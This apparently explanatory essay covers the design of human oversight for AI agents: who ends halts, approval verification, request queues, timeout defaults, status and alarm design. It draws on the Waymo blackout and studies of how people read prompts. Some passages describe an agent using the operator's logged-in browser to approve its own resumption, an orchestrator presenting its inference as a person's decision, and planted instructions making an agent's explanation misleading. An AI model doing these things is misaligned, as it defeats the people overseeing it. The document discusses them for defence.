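Even if an agent is not allowed to end its own halt, a person might not always have to end it. Arguably, temporary faults such as the email outage should clear by themselves. In machine safety, according to wenglor's *Start Function*, a safety relay may restart a machine automatically if an unexpected restart endangers nobody, but not after an emergency stop or where people can enter the area.

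The objection is sound for halts caused by something outside the run, since the first premise doesn't apply to them. But the harness should check whether the cause has cleared, because an agent trying to continue may conclude too quickly that a service has recovered. The harness also needs to know what happened to the interrupted action. If the same "temporary" fault keeps returning, the harness should eventually latch the halt and call someone. The limit on attempts should depend on how much harm one more could do.

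A second objection is that people become a bottleneck. If a company runs 200 agents and each halts three times a night, reviewing all 600 halts at two minutes each takes 20 hours. The reviews would also be poor. Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, a software developer's blog post, warns that showing people a vague approval prompt 40 times a day trains them to click without reading. Holloran considers this worse than no prompt, because the company then has a record that a person signed off.

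This is a good reason to ask people less often, but not to let agents decide. If the harness can clear 540 of the 600 halts because they are rate limits and short outages, the 60 left for people take two hours. Holloran suggests sorting actions by the damage a mistake could do. Minor, reversible actions would need no approval, visible ones such as emails would need it above a threshold, and deletions and payments would need it every time. Halts could be sorted the same way to determine which ones need a person.

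The third objection is that a supervising program can decide faster than a person. This is true, and a program also decides some questions better. For example, it won't misread a digit when comparing 15,988 records with an expected 16,000. But it is bad at judging whether an operator's suspicion was justified, because the facts needed may not be in any database. If the program is a language model reading the halted agent's account of events, it may also repeat the agent's mistake.

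Resuming a run is less urgent than stopping it. In the copying run, the harness can release the write lock at 2:35 and leave the run halted until a person decides whether to resume it.

### A rule by cause of halt

Whoever ends a halt needs to know whether the reason for it still applies, and who has that knowledge depends on the reason. The harness can itself check whether a service is working, but the operator may be the only one who knows what looked wrong about a record, and only an issuer can decide whether to grant new authority.

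| Cause of the halt | What must be true before the run continues | Who or what ends the halt |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary fault outside the run | The service works again, and the harness knows the outcome of the interrupted action | The harness, automatically |
| An operator's stop | The reason for the stop no longer applies | The operator who owns the stop, or whoever has taken it over |
| A failed check on the agent's work | Someone has found the cause and dealt with it | The person responsible for the work |
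| Missing, expired or withdrawn authority | A new grant covers what remains of the run | Whoever may issue that grant |

AgentCity, which requires a person's authorization before it leaves its DEGRADED state, is stricter than this about outages.

When an operator stops a run because of an external outage, it still counts as the operator's stop. The run should stay halted when the service returns, because the operator may have had other reasons for stopping it. If the outage was the only reason, the operator can say so when stopping the run ("hold until email works"), and the harness can then resume the run by itself once the service is back.

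Withdrawn authority needs more care than expired authority. If one manager revokes a run's grant and another manager is also entitled to issue one, the orchestrator could ask the second manager for a new grant. The request should therefore show who withdrew the last grant and why.

### Separation of duties and two-person release

*Separation of duties* means dividing a sensitive process so that no single person controls all of it. In accounting, for example, the employee who enters a payment can't also approve it. OSHA applies a version of this to lockout. Employers must inspect their lockout procedures at least once a year, and the inspector can't be someone who uses the procedure being inspected.

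The person who set an agent's task may be the wrong one to release the agent after a failed check. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database, and a check finds that 12 are missing. If the manager who assigned the work has promised the database by Monday, he has a reason to decide that the missing records don't matter. The person responsible for the customer data has less reason to overlook them.

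*Two-person release* requires two people to agree before a run continues. Suppose each reviewer misses one unsafe release in ten. If they work independently, both will miss about one in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and trusts it, the rate may stay close to one in ten. The harness should therefore hide each reviewer's decision from the other until both have answered. It should also check that the two accounts belong to different people.

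Requiring a second reviewer roughly doubles the work, and one can be hard to find at night, so the requirement makes sense only for releases that could do serious and irreversible harm. One person should always be able to halt a run, even if restarting it takes two, because an unnecessary halt usually does less harm than a missed one.

### When an orchestrator answers for a person

Whether an orchestrator should answer a sub-agent's request itself, instead of passing it on, depends on what authority it has received.

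Suppose the email sub-agent has 149 delayed messages and asks whether to send them. The operator has given the orchestrator a rule allowing it to approve up to 200 such notices a night. The orchestrator can approve this request, and the log should read "orchestrator, under the operator's rule on delay notices", not "operator". Otherwise, a later investigator would believe a person had looked at the messages. If the copying agent asks to delete 12 records, and company policy reserves deletions for a person, the orchestrator can only pass the request on.

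The orchestrator also shouldn't infer an answer. An operator who wrote "get this finished tonight" at 1:55 hasn't approved a deletion that the agent first proposed at 2:10. The orchestrator's task depends on the sub-agent finishing, so it has much the same motive as the sub-agent to read that message as approval. Storing the person's decision as a separate record, which the orchestrator can forward but not write, prevents it from passing off its own inference as the person's decision.

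### Verifying the approver

The platform should take the approver's identity from a login, never from the conversation or a field an agent can fill in, because a message that says "approved by the operator" doesn't prove who sent it. The platform can then check whether that person is on the list of people who may end this halt.

A person who can approve an agent's action may not have permission to take that action directly. In Holloran's example, a support worker approves a $5,000 refund that they couldn't issue by hand, so approving it through the agent gives them more authority than they were granted. Approvers should be required to hold the permission that the action needs. The platform also needs its own record of who approved what and when, because according to Holloran, the software kits for building agents record the decision but don't keep that audit trail.

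The approver also has to see the actual request. Holloran advises against relying on the model's explanation, because the same model chose the action. "I'm processing the customer's refund" sounds reasonable even if the amount is wrong. Ordinary code can use the order to produce "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", which makes the mistake obvious.

A login check can't reliably show that a person ended a halt when the agent works on the operator's own computer. An agent that can control the operator's browser can open the approval page and click "resume", and the platform will record the operator's name. The agent doesn't need a password because the operator is already logged in. For halts that only a person may end, the confirmation should come from something the agent can't control, such as the operator's phone or a physical security key.

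## What happens when nobody answers

If only one person is allowed to end a halt, the run has to wait while that person is asleep, on holiday or busy with other requests. Busy operators are the hardest case to plan for, because a problem that makes one agent ask for help may make thousands ask at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

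At some junctions, though, a car sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. These workers usually respond within seconds, but they don't drive the cars, and each car waits until it gets a response. In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. and responses slowed. Some cars stayed at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

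Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. The figure of 1,500 stalled cars in some reports is a count of stops. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also submitted on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked firefighters on their way to the substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't explain every blockage.

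Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of those calls on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, ended up texting Waymo's co-chief executive the locations of stopped cars. One text, sent at 5:46 p.m., was about a car blocking a fire engine (Mass Transit, 2026, republished from the San Francisco Chronicle).

### Waymo's changes and its critics

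Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and is now adapting them to its current scale. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. An internal alert goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems.

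Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the disruption an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. This fits Waymo's own account that the cars could handle dark signals but sent requests faster than people could answer them.

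Before Waymo had explained itself, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested another possible cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Smith wrote that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays even longer than a staff shortage alone would. The order of the answers may have mattered too, because some stopped cars were blocked by others and couldn't move even if their own requests were answered.

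Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) later reported that about 70 remote workers are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo says it plans staffing using records of requests by city and time of day, and forecasts of trips and mileage. If half of the 829 cars had requested help at once, 70 workers would have had about six requests each, not counting any from other cities. At a city hearing in March, a Waymo manager couldn't say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

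Regulators have said little about the cause. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a larger service area in August, after staff had asked how Waymo protects riders during major disruptions, but it made no finding on the blackout. San Francisco had asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. The senator's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says that no federal standards govern remote assistance and that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. From 1 July 2026, California law requires a hotline on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

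### A queue of 10,000 agents

An invented example shows how a well-staffed team can fall behind. A company runs 10,000 agents, and each asks a person for something once every 500 minutes on average, so 20 requests arrive per minute. The company has 50 operators who take two minutes per answer, so they can answer 25 requests per minute.

On an ordinary day, this is plenty. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, models such requests as a queue in which each one arrives independently of the others. In this kind of queue, the average wait is

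*W* = *P* / (*C* − *λ*)

where *P* is the probability that every operator is busy when a request arrives, *C* is the number of requests the operators can answer per minute, and *λ* is the number that arrive. Here *P* is about 0.087, so the average wait is 0.087 / (25 − 20) = 0.017 minutes, or about one second.

Then a login service that all the agents use develops a fault, and requests rise to 60 per minute for 20 minutes. In that time 1,200 requests arrive and the operators answer 500, which leaves 700 waiting. If the operators answer in order of arrival, the last request waits 700 / 25 = 28 minutes.

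The queue also remains after the fault ends. Once requests fall back to 20 per minute, the operators reduce the backlog by only five per minute, so they need another 140 minutes to clear it. About 2,600 requests wait longer than ten minutes, and about 1,800 of those arrive after the fault ends.

Staffing slightly above the average works when agents' requests have unrelated causes. The company would expect about 400 requests in any 20 minutes, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 460. A single fault that affects every agent can push it to 1,200, which chance would practically never do. This risk is easier to overlook in a larger fleet. Random variation is smaller relative to the total, so spare operators look more wasteful, even though a shared fault can still triple the requests.

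*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) studied a model of remote help for self-driving cars in which each car that needed help created several jobs at once. The size of these batches affected performance more than how often they arrived. A fault shared by many systems effectively creates one very large batch.

### Shortening the queue

Keeping up with 60 requests per minute would take 120 operators, and on an ordinary day about 80 of them would have nothing to do. Reducing the number of requests is usually cheaper.

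The fault in the example adds 800 requests, all with the same cause. If the harness detects this and asks one operator one question, the other requests stay at 20 per minute and no backlog forms. Waymo's blackout marking works similarly. But a wrong answer then affects all 800 runs. Grouping requests suits facts, such as "the login service is down", better than permissions, because an approval has to match the particular action.

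An alert on the number of requests also helps. In the example, an alert set at 40 requests in one minute would go off within the first minute of the fault, when at most 35 requests were waiting. It would rarely go off by chance. The company could then hold off on starting new runs, which is roughly what Koopman thinks Waymo should have done.

When a backlog forms, operators should answer the most urgent requests first. If 100 of 700 waiting requests will lead to harm unless they are answered within ten minutes, operators can answer all 100 in four minutes. The harness should also withdraw requests that no longer need an answer. Waymo says its cars resolve most of their questions themselves before a remote worker replies.

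### Five defaults for an unanswered request

Some requests will get no answer, so the harness needs a deadline and a default outcome. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, every request for human approval has a deadline, and the policy sets a safe default for a timeout. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organization choose whether a timeout ends the operation or leaves it on hold.

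*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design choices, objects to timeouts because a harness that refuses a request at a deadline is answering for the person. Under the catalogue's own rule, a running harness never answers an approval request automatically, though it may send one reminder. The catalogue acknowledges that the agent may stall as a result.

The objection is right that after a timeout, the log and the model should both receive "nobody answered" instead of "refused", because an operator who slept through a request hasn't judged it. But the operator didn't choose to keep the agent waiting forever either, and that may be worse than a refusal.

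When nobody answers, the harness has five main defaults. It can refuse the action, cancel the whole run, escalate the request to someone else, fall back to a narrower task, or proceed without an answer. The table compares them for two actions from the copying run: permanently deleting 12 duplicate records, and releasing the write lock before the company's website starts rejecting customers' changes.

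| Default | Deleting the records | Releasing the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Safe, since the duplicates can stay for now | Harmful, since customers can't make changes |
| Cancel the run | Safe for the records, but loses the chance to continue | Works only if cancelling also releases the lock |
| Escalate | Safe while the next person decides | Works only if that person answers in time |
| Narrower task | Mark the 12 records for review and delete none | Release the lock, but copy nothing more |
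| Proceed | Unsafe, since nobody can undo a mistake | Reasonable, if the company agreed to it beforehand |

Escalation only postpones the decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes escalation as suspending the agent until a person, a workflow or an agent with more authority responds. If none responds, the run keeps waiting, so the last step in any escalation needs a default action. The same event should also be unlikely to overload the people at more than one step. Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars in San Francisco had also slowed its answers on the first responder hotline.

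A narrower task can reduce the harm from both acting and waiting, but developers have to design it in advance. It is most valuable when an action is irreversible and delaying it also does harm. *UPA* lists permanently blocking a bank account as an action that should need approval. If a thief is emptying the account while the request waits, refusing to act lets the theft continue, but a permanent block could harm the wrong customer. A temporary freeze on outgoing payments limits both harms until someone answers.

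The agent can also continue with unrelated tasks until the decision arrives, as in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), where an action that needs approval returns a "pending" notice. This keeps one unanswered request from holding up everything else, but an urgent action that needs approval still has to wait.

### When failing closed is dangerous

*SARC* requires the harness to deny an action if no operator can respond within the action's "reversibility window", the time during which someone can still undo it. *SARC* argues that if actions were allowed by default, the check would disappear whenever operators were too busy. An attacker could then flood the operators with requests and wait for a dangerous one to time out.

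This argument is strong where the harm comes from acting, but it doesn't deal with harm from failing to act. Failing closed protects people only if not acting leaves the system in a safe state. Waymo's cars failed closed by not crossing when they got no answer. That would be harmless in an empty car park, but a car that stops in a junction can block an ambulance.

For each action, developers can ask what happens if it goes ahead wrongly and what happens if it is delayed for an hour, a day or a weekend. If only a wrong action would do harm, the harness should refuse. If only a delay would do harm, proceeding may be the better default, provided that a person has approved that default in advance and the harness, not the agent, decides when it applies. If both would do harm and no narrower task exists, the company needs enough people on call to answer in time.

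William Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by Mass Transit, argued that Waymo's cars could have avoided the jams if they had been able to proceed without the extra check. The 7,000 successful crossings give this some support. But the cars presumably requested checks at the junctions where their confidence was lowest, so success elsewhere doesn't show that crossing those junctions without a check would have been equally safe. Waymo's blackout marking is a better remedy than removing the check, because it gives the car some of the information it was requesting.

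### Limits that end a wait unnoticed

Even if a harness sets no deadline, other parts of the system may impose one:

- **Credentials expire.** The copying run's login runs out whether or not the run is doing anything.
- **Tasks have lifetimes.** Under the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server may delete a task once its lifetime has passed, even if the task is waiting for input. A person who answers later is answering a question that no longer exists.
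- **Platforms delete stored work.** A platform that hosts agents may discard the checkpoints of runs that have been idle for days, as *ModelLess* does with those of paused model servers.

These limits apply whether or not the wait matters. When a wait begins, the harness should therefore find the earliest limit that would cause damage and set its own deadline before that limit. It may be able to extend a task's lifetime or move a checkpoint to longer-term storage, but it may lack the authority to renew a credential.

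### The copying run on a Friday night

Suppose the copying run starts on a Friday night and takes its write lock at 2:00 a.m. on Saturday. At 2:16, after batch 32, the harness counts 15,988 records in the new database instead of 16,000 and halts the run. It sends "Run needs attention" to a shared inbox. Nobody is assigned to the request, and anyone who sees it over the weekend may assume a colleague is dealing with it.

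In this example, only the run's credential can remove the lock, the task containing the question about the missing records expires after 24 hours, and the platform deletes checkpoints after 48 hours.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Saturday, 3:00 a.m. | The website starts rejecting customers' changes. The credential expires, so the harness can no longer release the lock. |
| Sunday, 2:16 a.m. | The task expires, and the server deletes it along with its question. |
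| Monday, 2:16 a.m. | The platform deletes the checkpoint. |
| Monday, 9:00 a.m. | The operator reads the message. |

If 20 customers try to change their records each hour, the website rejects 1,080 changes in those 54 hours. The operator also has no checkpoint to resume from and has to work out from the databases what the run had done.

The same halt does much less damage when each problem has an owner and a default action. The harness phones the operator on call at 2:16 and a data engineer at 2:26, but neither answers. At 2:35 it releases the lock, as the company agreed when it authorized the run, and records the time. It does not resume copying, because nobody has explained the missing records.

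The harness has 25 minutes before the credential expires. It uses a fixed query, not the agent, to compare the customer numbers in the two databases and list the 12 that are missing. It then saves the list, the checkpoint and the open question in storage that won't delete them over the weekend, and assigns the question to the data engineer by name. On Monday the engineer can start with the 12 missing records. Before the run continues, it will need a new credential and a check for edits customers made over the weekend.

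The question can wait until Monday if nobody needs the new database until later in the week. But if the company plans to switch its website over at 8:00 on Monday morning, the engineer will arrive an hour too late. In that case, the company has to decide before the run starts whether to pay someone to be available over the weekend or postpone the switch by default.

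## How operators see the state of an agent

The message "Run needs attention", which sat in a shared inbox all weekend, was accurate but left out almost everything its readers needed, including who was supposed to act. The harness had recorded most of this information but didn't include it.

### What a status line should contain

An operator looking at a halted run needs six facts:

- the state of the run
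- what caused it
- when it began
- what the run is holding, such as a lock, a customer's money or a person's time
- the next deadline, and what happens then if nobody acts
- who can end the state

Take the copying run at 2:20 a.m. on Saturday, four minutes after the failed count. A bad status line would be "Customer copy: waiting for user". A better one would be:

> The harness paused the customer copy run at 2:16 a.m. The new database has 15,988 records instead of 16,000. The run holds the write lock, so customers' changes are queuing. At 2:35 the harness will release the lock and keep the run paused. The run needs the on-call data engineer.

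Nobody who reads the bad line has a reason to hurry, and the data engineer may not realize that "user" means them.

The easiest fact to leave out of an agent's status is what the run is holding, because that lies outside the agent itself. An agent that pauses halfway through booking a hotel may leave $300 reserved on a customer's card, and the customer may be the first to notice.

Agent protocols supply only some of these facts. In the Model Context Protocol extension for long tasks, each task has a status, a creation time, the time of its last update, a lifetime and an optional message. The last update isn't necessarily when the state began. If the server rewords the message at 2:30, a task that has been waiting since 2:16 appears to have just changed. The lifetime shows when the server may discard the task, not when the lock starts to harm customers. The harness has to add what the run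 is holding and who can end the state.

### The four signals of NE 107

Makers of factory instruments had to decide how much of a device's condition to show, and to whom. As sensors began to diagnose more of their own faults, they produced more messages than operators could use. PROFIBUS, an organization for industrial communication standards, explains that operators need to know whether a measurement is valid, while technicians need to know what to repair.

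NAMUR, a Germany-based association of companies that use such instruments, addressed this in its recommendation NE 107, which sorts each device's diagnoses into four status signals. The OPC Foundation's *5.1.8 DeviceHealth property* defines the same four, plus "normal". The agent equivalents in the last column are suggestions.

| Signal | What it means for an instrument | Possible equivalent for an agent |
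|---|---|---|
| Failure | A fault has made the reading invalid | A broken tool has corrupted the agent's results |
| Function check | The reading is temporarily invalid because of a test or manual operation | The agent is rehearsing on copies of the databases |
| Out of specification | The device is outside its range, or its own checks have found a deviation | A fallback model that nobody has tested on this task has taken over |
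| Maintenance required | The reading is valid, but the device will soon wear out or lose a function | The agent's credential will expire before the work is finished |

The signals show how much to trust the output. According to ABB, a reading marked "maintenance required" should still be as accurate as specified, and one marked "out of specification" may be useful but is probably less accurate. After a "failure" signal, the user should treat the reading as invalid.

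Agents could use the same distinction. An operator who sees "model endpoint B is active" has to work out what that means for the refunds the agent is issuing. "Out of specification: untested model" is more useful to that operator, and the engineer fixing the endpoint can still open the details.

The maintenance signal may be the most useful to copy, since neither A2A nor MCP has a status that warns of a problem before it happens. Suppose the new database slows down and each batch takes 60 seconds instead of 30. By 2:05 the harness can calculate that the 60-minute credential will expire with 20 batches left. An operator who learns this then has almost an hour to arrange a new credential and decide what to do about the lock.

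A display needs to show both these signals and the run's state, because a paused run may have produced good results and a run in normal operation may be out of specification.

According to NAMUR's *NE 107 has been revised*, an instrument should show only one signal at a time, and the 2017 edition of NE 107 ranks the signals and calls for any change to be shown immediately. Showing one signal per run is also sensible on a screen that lists hundreds of runs, but the harness still has to store the other signals, just as it stores every cause of a halt.

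A harder problem is that an instrument's maker specifies its range in advance, but many companies have no such specification for their agents. The harness can report that an agent is outside its tested conditions only if someone has recorded those conditions.

### When a state change should raise an alarm

An alarm needs a better reason than a status display does, because it interrupts people who aren't looking at the display. The main references on alarms for process plants are ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2, and *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191, from EEMUA, a British association of industrial companies. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) gives the definition of an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response".

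HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that every alarm should have a defined response, and that operators should have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

Most of the copying run's state changes fail this test. When the email service goes down at 2:05 a.m., the harness stops the emails by itself, so the operator has nothing to do. That change belongs on the status display and in the log. The failed count at 2:16 qualifies because someone has 19 minutes to find the missing records before the harness releases the lock.

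IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' institution, collects benchmarks from ISA-18.2 and an earlier edition of EEMUA 191:

- **Average rate:** about one alarm every ten minutes per operator console. More than two is poor.
- **Flood:** a period that begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. The system should spend less than 1% of its time in flood.
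- **Priorities:** about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high.
- **Stale alarms:** fewer than five that have stayed active for a long time, such as 24 hours.

The average rate assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, act and see the plant respond. Some agent requests take much less time, so a company shouldn't copy the number without checking it. The IChemE Safety Centre says that the benchmarks suit large plants with central control rooms and that others may need to adjust them. A company can still use the same method, which is to measure how long a proper response takes and send people no more requests than they can handle.

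In the earlier example of 10,000 agents and 50 operators, each operator receives four requests every ten minutes on an ordinary day. During the login fault, the rate rises to 12, which counts as a flood. Once the fault ends, the rate returns to four and no longer counts as a flood, but the operators need another 140 minutes to clear the backlog. A company with many agents should therefore track how many requests are waiting as well as how many arrive.

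Plants also let operators *shelve* an alarm, which hides it for a limited time. An engineer who is already looking for the 12 missing records doesn't need a reminder every five minutes. Shelving should silence the alarm but leave the run halted, and the alarm returns when the time limit expires, in case the engineer has forgotten the problem.

Poor alarm systems can far exceed the benchmarks. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account in which investigators at the oil company Esso counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about one every five seconds, which is too fast for anyone to assess them. Even a single alarm can fail if people don't believe it, as with the stall warning on Air France 447.

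### The Milford Haven explosion

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire that shut down the unit supplying the rest of the cracking plant. Every unit in that plant shut down that morning except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how flammable liquid was flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system to the flare, which burns off waste gas. The flare system couldn't handle that much liquid, and an outlet pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded about five hours after the trouble began. The fires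 burned until Tuesday evening.

Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for those five hours. HSE found that there were so many alarms that operators responded less effectively, and that the control panel's graphics did not give them the overview of the process they needed. It also lists other causes, including poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

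An overview might have exposed the false valve reading, because a vessel shouldn't keep filling while its outlet is open. Fewer alarms would not have corrected the reading. For the copying run, an equivalent display would show 16,000 records sent and 15,988 counted in the new database. An operator could then see that something was wrong even if every tool call had reported success.

### How state changes reach the console

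A console can get information about a run in four ways: by checking repeatedly (*polling*), keeping a connection open for updates (*streaming*), receiving messages at a web address it has supplied (*webhooks*), or requesting a list of tasks.

A2A defines all four, although agents don't have to support streaming or webhooks. When a console subscribes to a task's stream, the first event must contain the task's current state, so that the console doesn't miss a change that happened between its last check and the start of the stream. Webhooks suit long waits because the console doesn't have to stay connected.

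A2A's list request can filter tasks by state, so an operator can list every task in AUTH_REQUIRED. But the most recently updated tasks come first, and each page holds 50 tasks by default, or up to 100 if the client asks. With the default page size, if 700 tasks are waiting, the one that has waited longest is at the end of page 14. The console should fetch every page and sort the tasks by deadline itself.

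According to Model Context Protocol, clients poll for a task's state by default, and the server can suggest how often. A client can also subscribe to updates for particular tasks if the server offers them, and each update contains the task's full state.

MCP no longer has a way to list tasks, so a client that loses a task's ID can't find the task through the server. The harness needs its own durable list of tasks, or operators might never see a pending approval request.

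With both streaming and webhooks, a broken connection looks the same as a run that has no new updates. A console should therefore poll occasionally even when it receives updates, and show when it last confirmed the state. An operator who sees "Running, confirmed at 2:15" at 2:40 can tell that the status may be out of date, which "running" alone would not show.

### When "failed" means "needs a login"

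A console can also show the wrong state even when it receives an update promptly. Corti, which makes AI software for healthcare, offers its A2A agents through two interfaces, JSON-RPC and REST. According to Corti, a task that needs authentication appears as AUTH_REQUIRED in JSON-RPC but as FAILED in REST, with a message describing the reason. The task hasn't ended, and it can resume once someone authenticates.

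The REST interface reports rejected tasks as FAILED too. That does less damage, because a rejected task really is over.

Suppose the copying run used a platform with the same mapping, and its database login stopped working after batch 60. An operator who saw only "failed" could make three mistakes:

1. The operator starts a new run from the first record, which will copy 30,000 records a second time.
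2. The new run needs the same login, so it also shows "failed". The operator suspects a software fault and calls a developer, when the database administrator could have fixed the problem in a few minutes.
3. The administrator eventually renews the login, and the original task resumes alongside the new one. Two runs are now writing to the same database.

An operator who reads the message can avoid these problems, but software often acts on the status alone. A2A defines FAILED as a terminal status, so a console may stop watching the task or start a replacement automatically. A company using such an interface should make its console check the reason before treating any failure as final, and cancel the old task before starting another.

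Corti's stream closes when a task reaches AUTH_REQUIRED or INPUT_REQUIRED, and the client has to subscribe again or send a new message to get more updates. A console that does neither could still show a task as waiting for a login long after the task has resumed.

MCP can be misleading in the same way, because a server may mark a task as failed once its lifetime runs out. A request that nobody answered could then look like a technical fault.

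### How well people read approval prompts

Even when a status is correct and an alert is prompt, their usefulness depends on the person reading them. The best recent evidence for this comes from coding agents, whose users receive permission requests many times a day.

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so neither rate proves that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more closely, but they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design.

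To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but didn't know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

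That decline fits the idea that people stop reading, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

The claim that people miss about a third of dangerous commands comes from a browser game in which players approved or denied an imaginary coding agent's commands against the clock. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's developer analyzes 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 plays. The average player caught 66.3% of the threats.

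| | Anthropic's study | scalex.dev's game |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | Anyone who played, over 40,000 plays |
| Dangerous commands | One per session | About 34% of all commands |
| Did people know to look for them? | No | Yes |
| Dangerous commands missed | 86.4% | 33.7% |

The developer points out that it was a short game, not an academic study. Real threats are much rarer than one command in three, and people who expect them presumably look harder, so "a third" is probably too low an estimate for ordinary work. Anthropic's study is closer to ordinary work in this respect, but its testers had no code of their own to lose, so 86% may be too high. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing manual prompts with its automatic checker as the default. The checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

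The game is more informative about which dangers people miss. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file, but 35% of commands that went beyond the agent's task, such as one that reads stored passwords. They also blocked harmless commands; for example, 45% refused to let the agent delete old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

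Both sources support asking people less often, which is also the point of the alarm benchmarks. But automatic checks can also change an agent's state. If Claude Code's checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person. When it runs without a user interface, it has nobody to ask, and Anthropic says the process ends. An operator who left such a run working overnight needs to see that repeated blocks ended it, and which actions the checker blocked.

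### The agent's explanation and the actual action

The quickest way to fill in a status line or approval prompt is to have the agent explain why it stopped and what it wants to do. The explanation may well be right, and the agent may be the only source for some of it, such as why a record looked suspicious. But the explanation comes from the model under review, and according to Holloran, it will sound just as convincing if an attacker has planted instructions in a web page or support ticket.

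Anthropic dealt with the same risk in its automatic checker by giving it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tools' results. The checker is meant to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". When Anthropic included both the agent's messages and the tools' results, the checker did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. A person can't ignore a persuasive explanation as completely as software can, so a prompt should put the action first and label the explanation as the agent's.

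Some tools already provide the information such a prompt needs. According to AWS, when an agent built on Amazon Bedrock asks for confirmation, it returns the name of the function it would call and the values it would pass.

Showing a command's exact arguments is sometimes not enough for an operator to judge it. The command players missed most often in scalex.dev's game was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored as "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed the script's contents. Since most players approved the command anyway, the harness should state the important effect in the prompt itself, for example "sends data to api.bundle.track".

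Suppose that in the copying run the agent asks to "remove the 12 duplicate records", but its deletion command would match 212 records because of a mistake in the search condition. Operators can't see the error in the agent's sentence, and those who don't read database code might miss it in the raw command too. The harness can run the same search without deleting anything and compare the results with the new database. The prompt would then read "Delete 212 records from the old database. 200 of them have no other copy."

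Someone has to write that check for each kind of action, and a harness won't have one for every command an agent might run. When a command has no check, the harness should show it in full and mark its effect as unknown, so that the operator doesn't mistake the agent's description for a checked result.

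## Choosing the set of states to expose

A console can show only the distinctions that the harness records, so someone has to decide which conditions get their own names. The Model Context Protocol has five task statuses and PackML has 17 machine states, and there are good reasons for both.

### Few states or many

Every program that reads a run's status has to interpret every possible value. Developers can learn five statuses quickly and test their software against all of them, and one company's console can then read the status of another company's runs.

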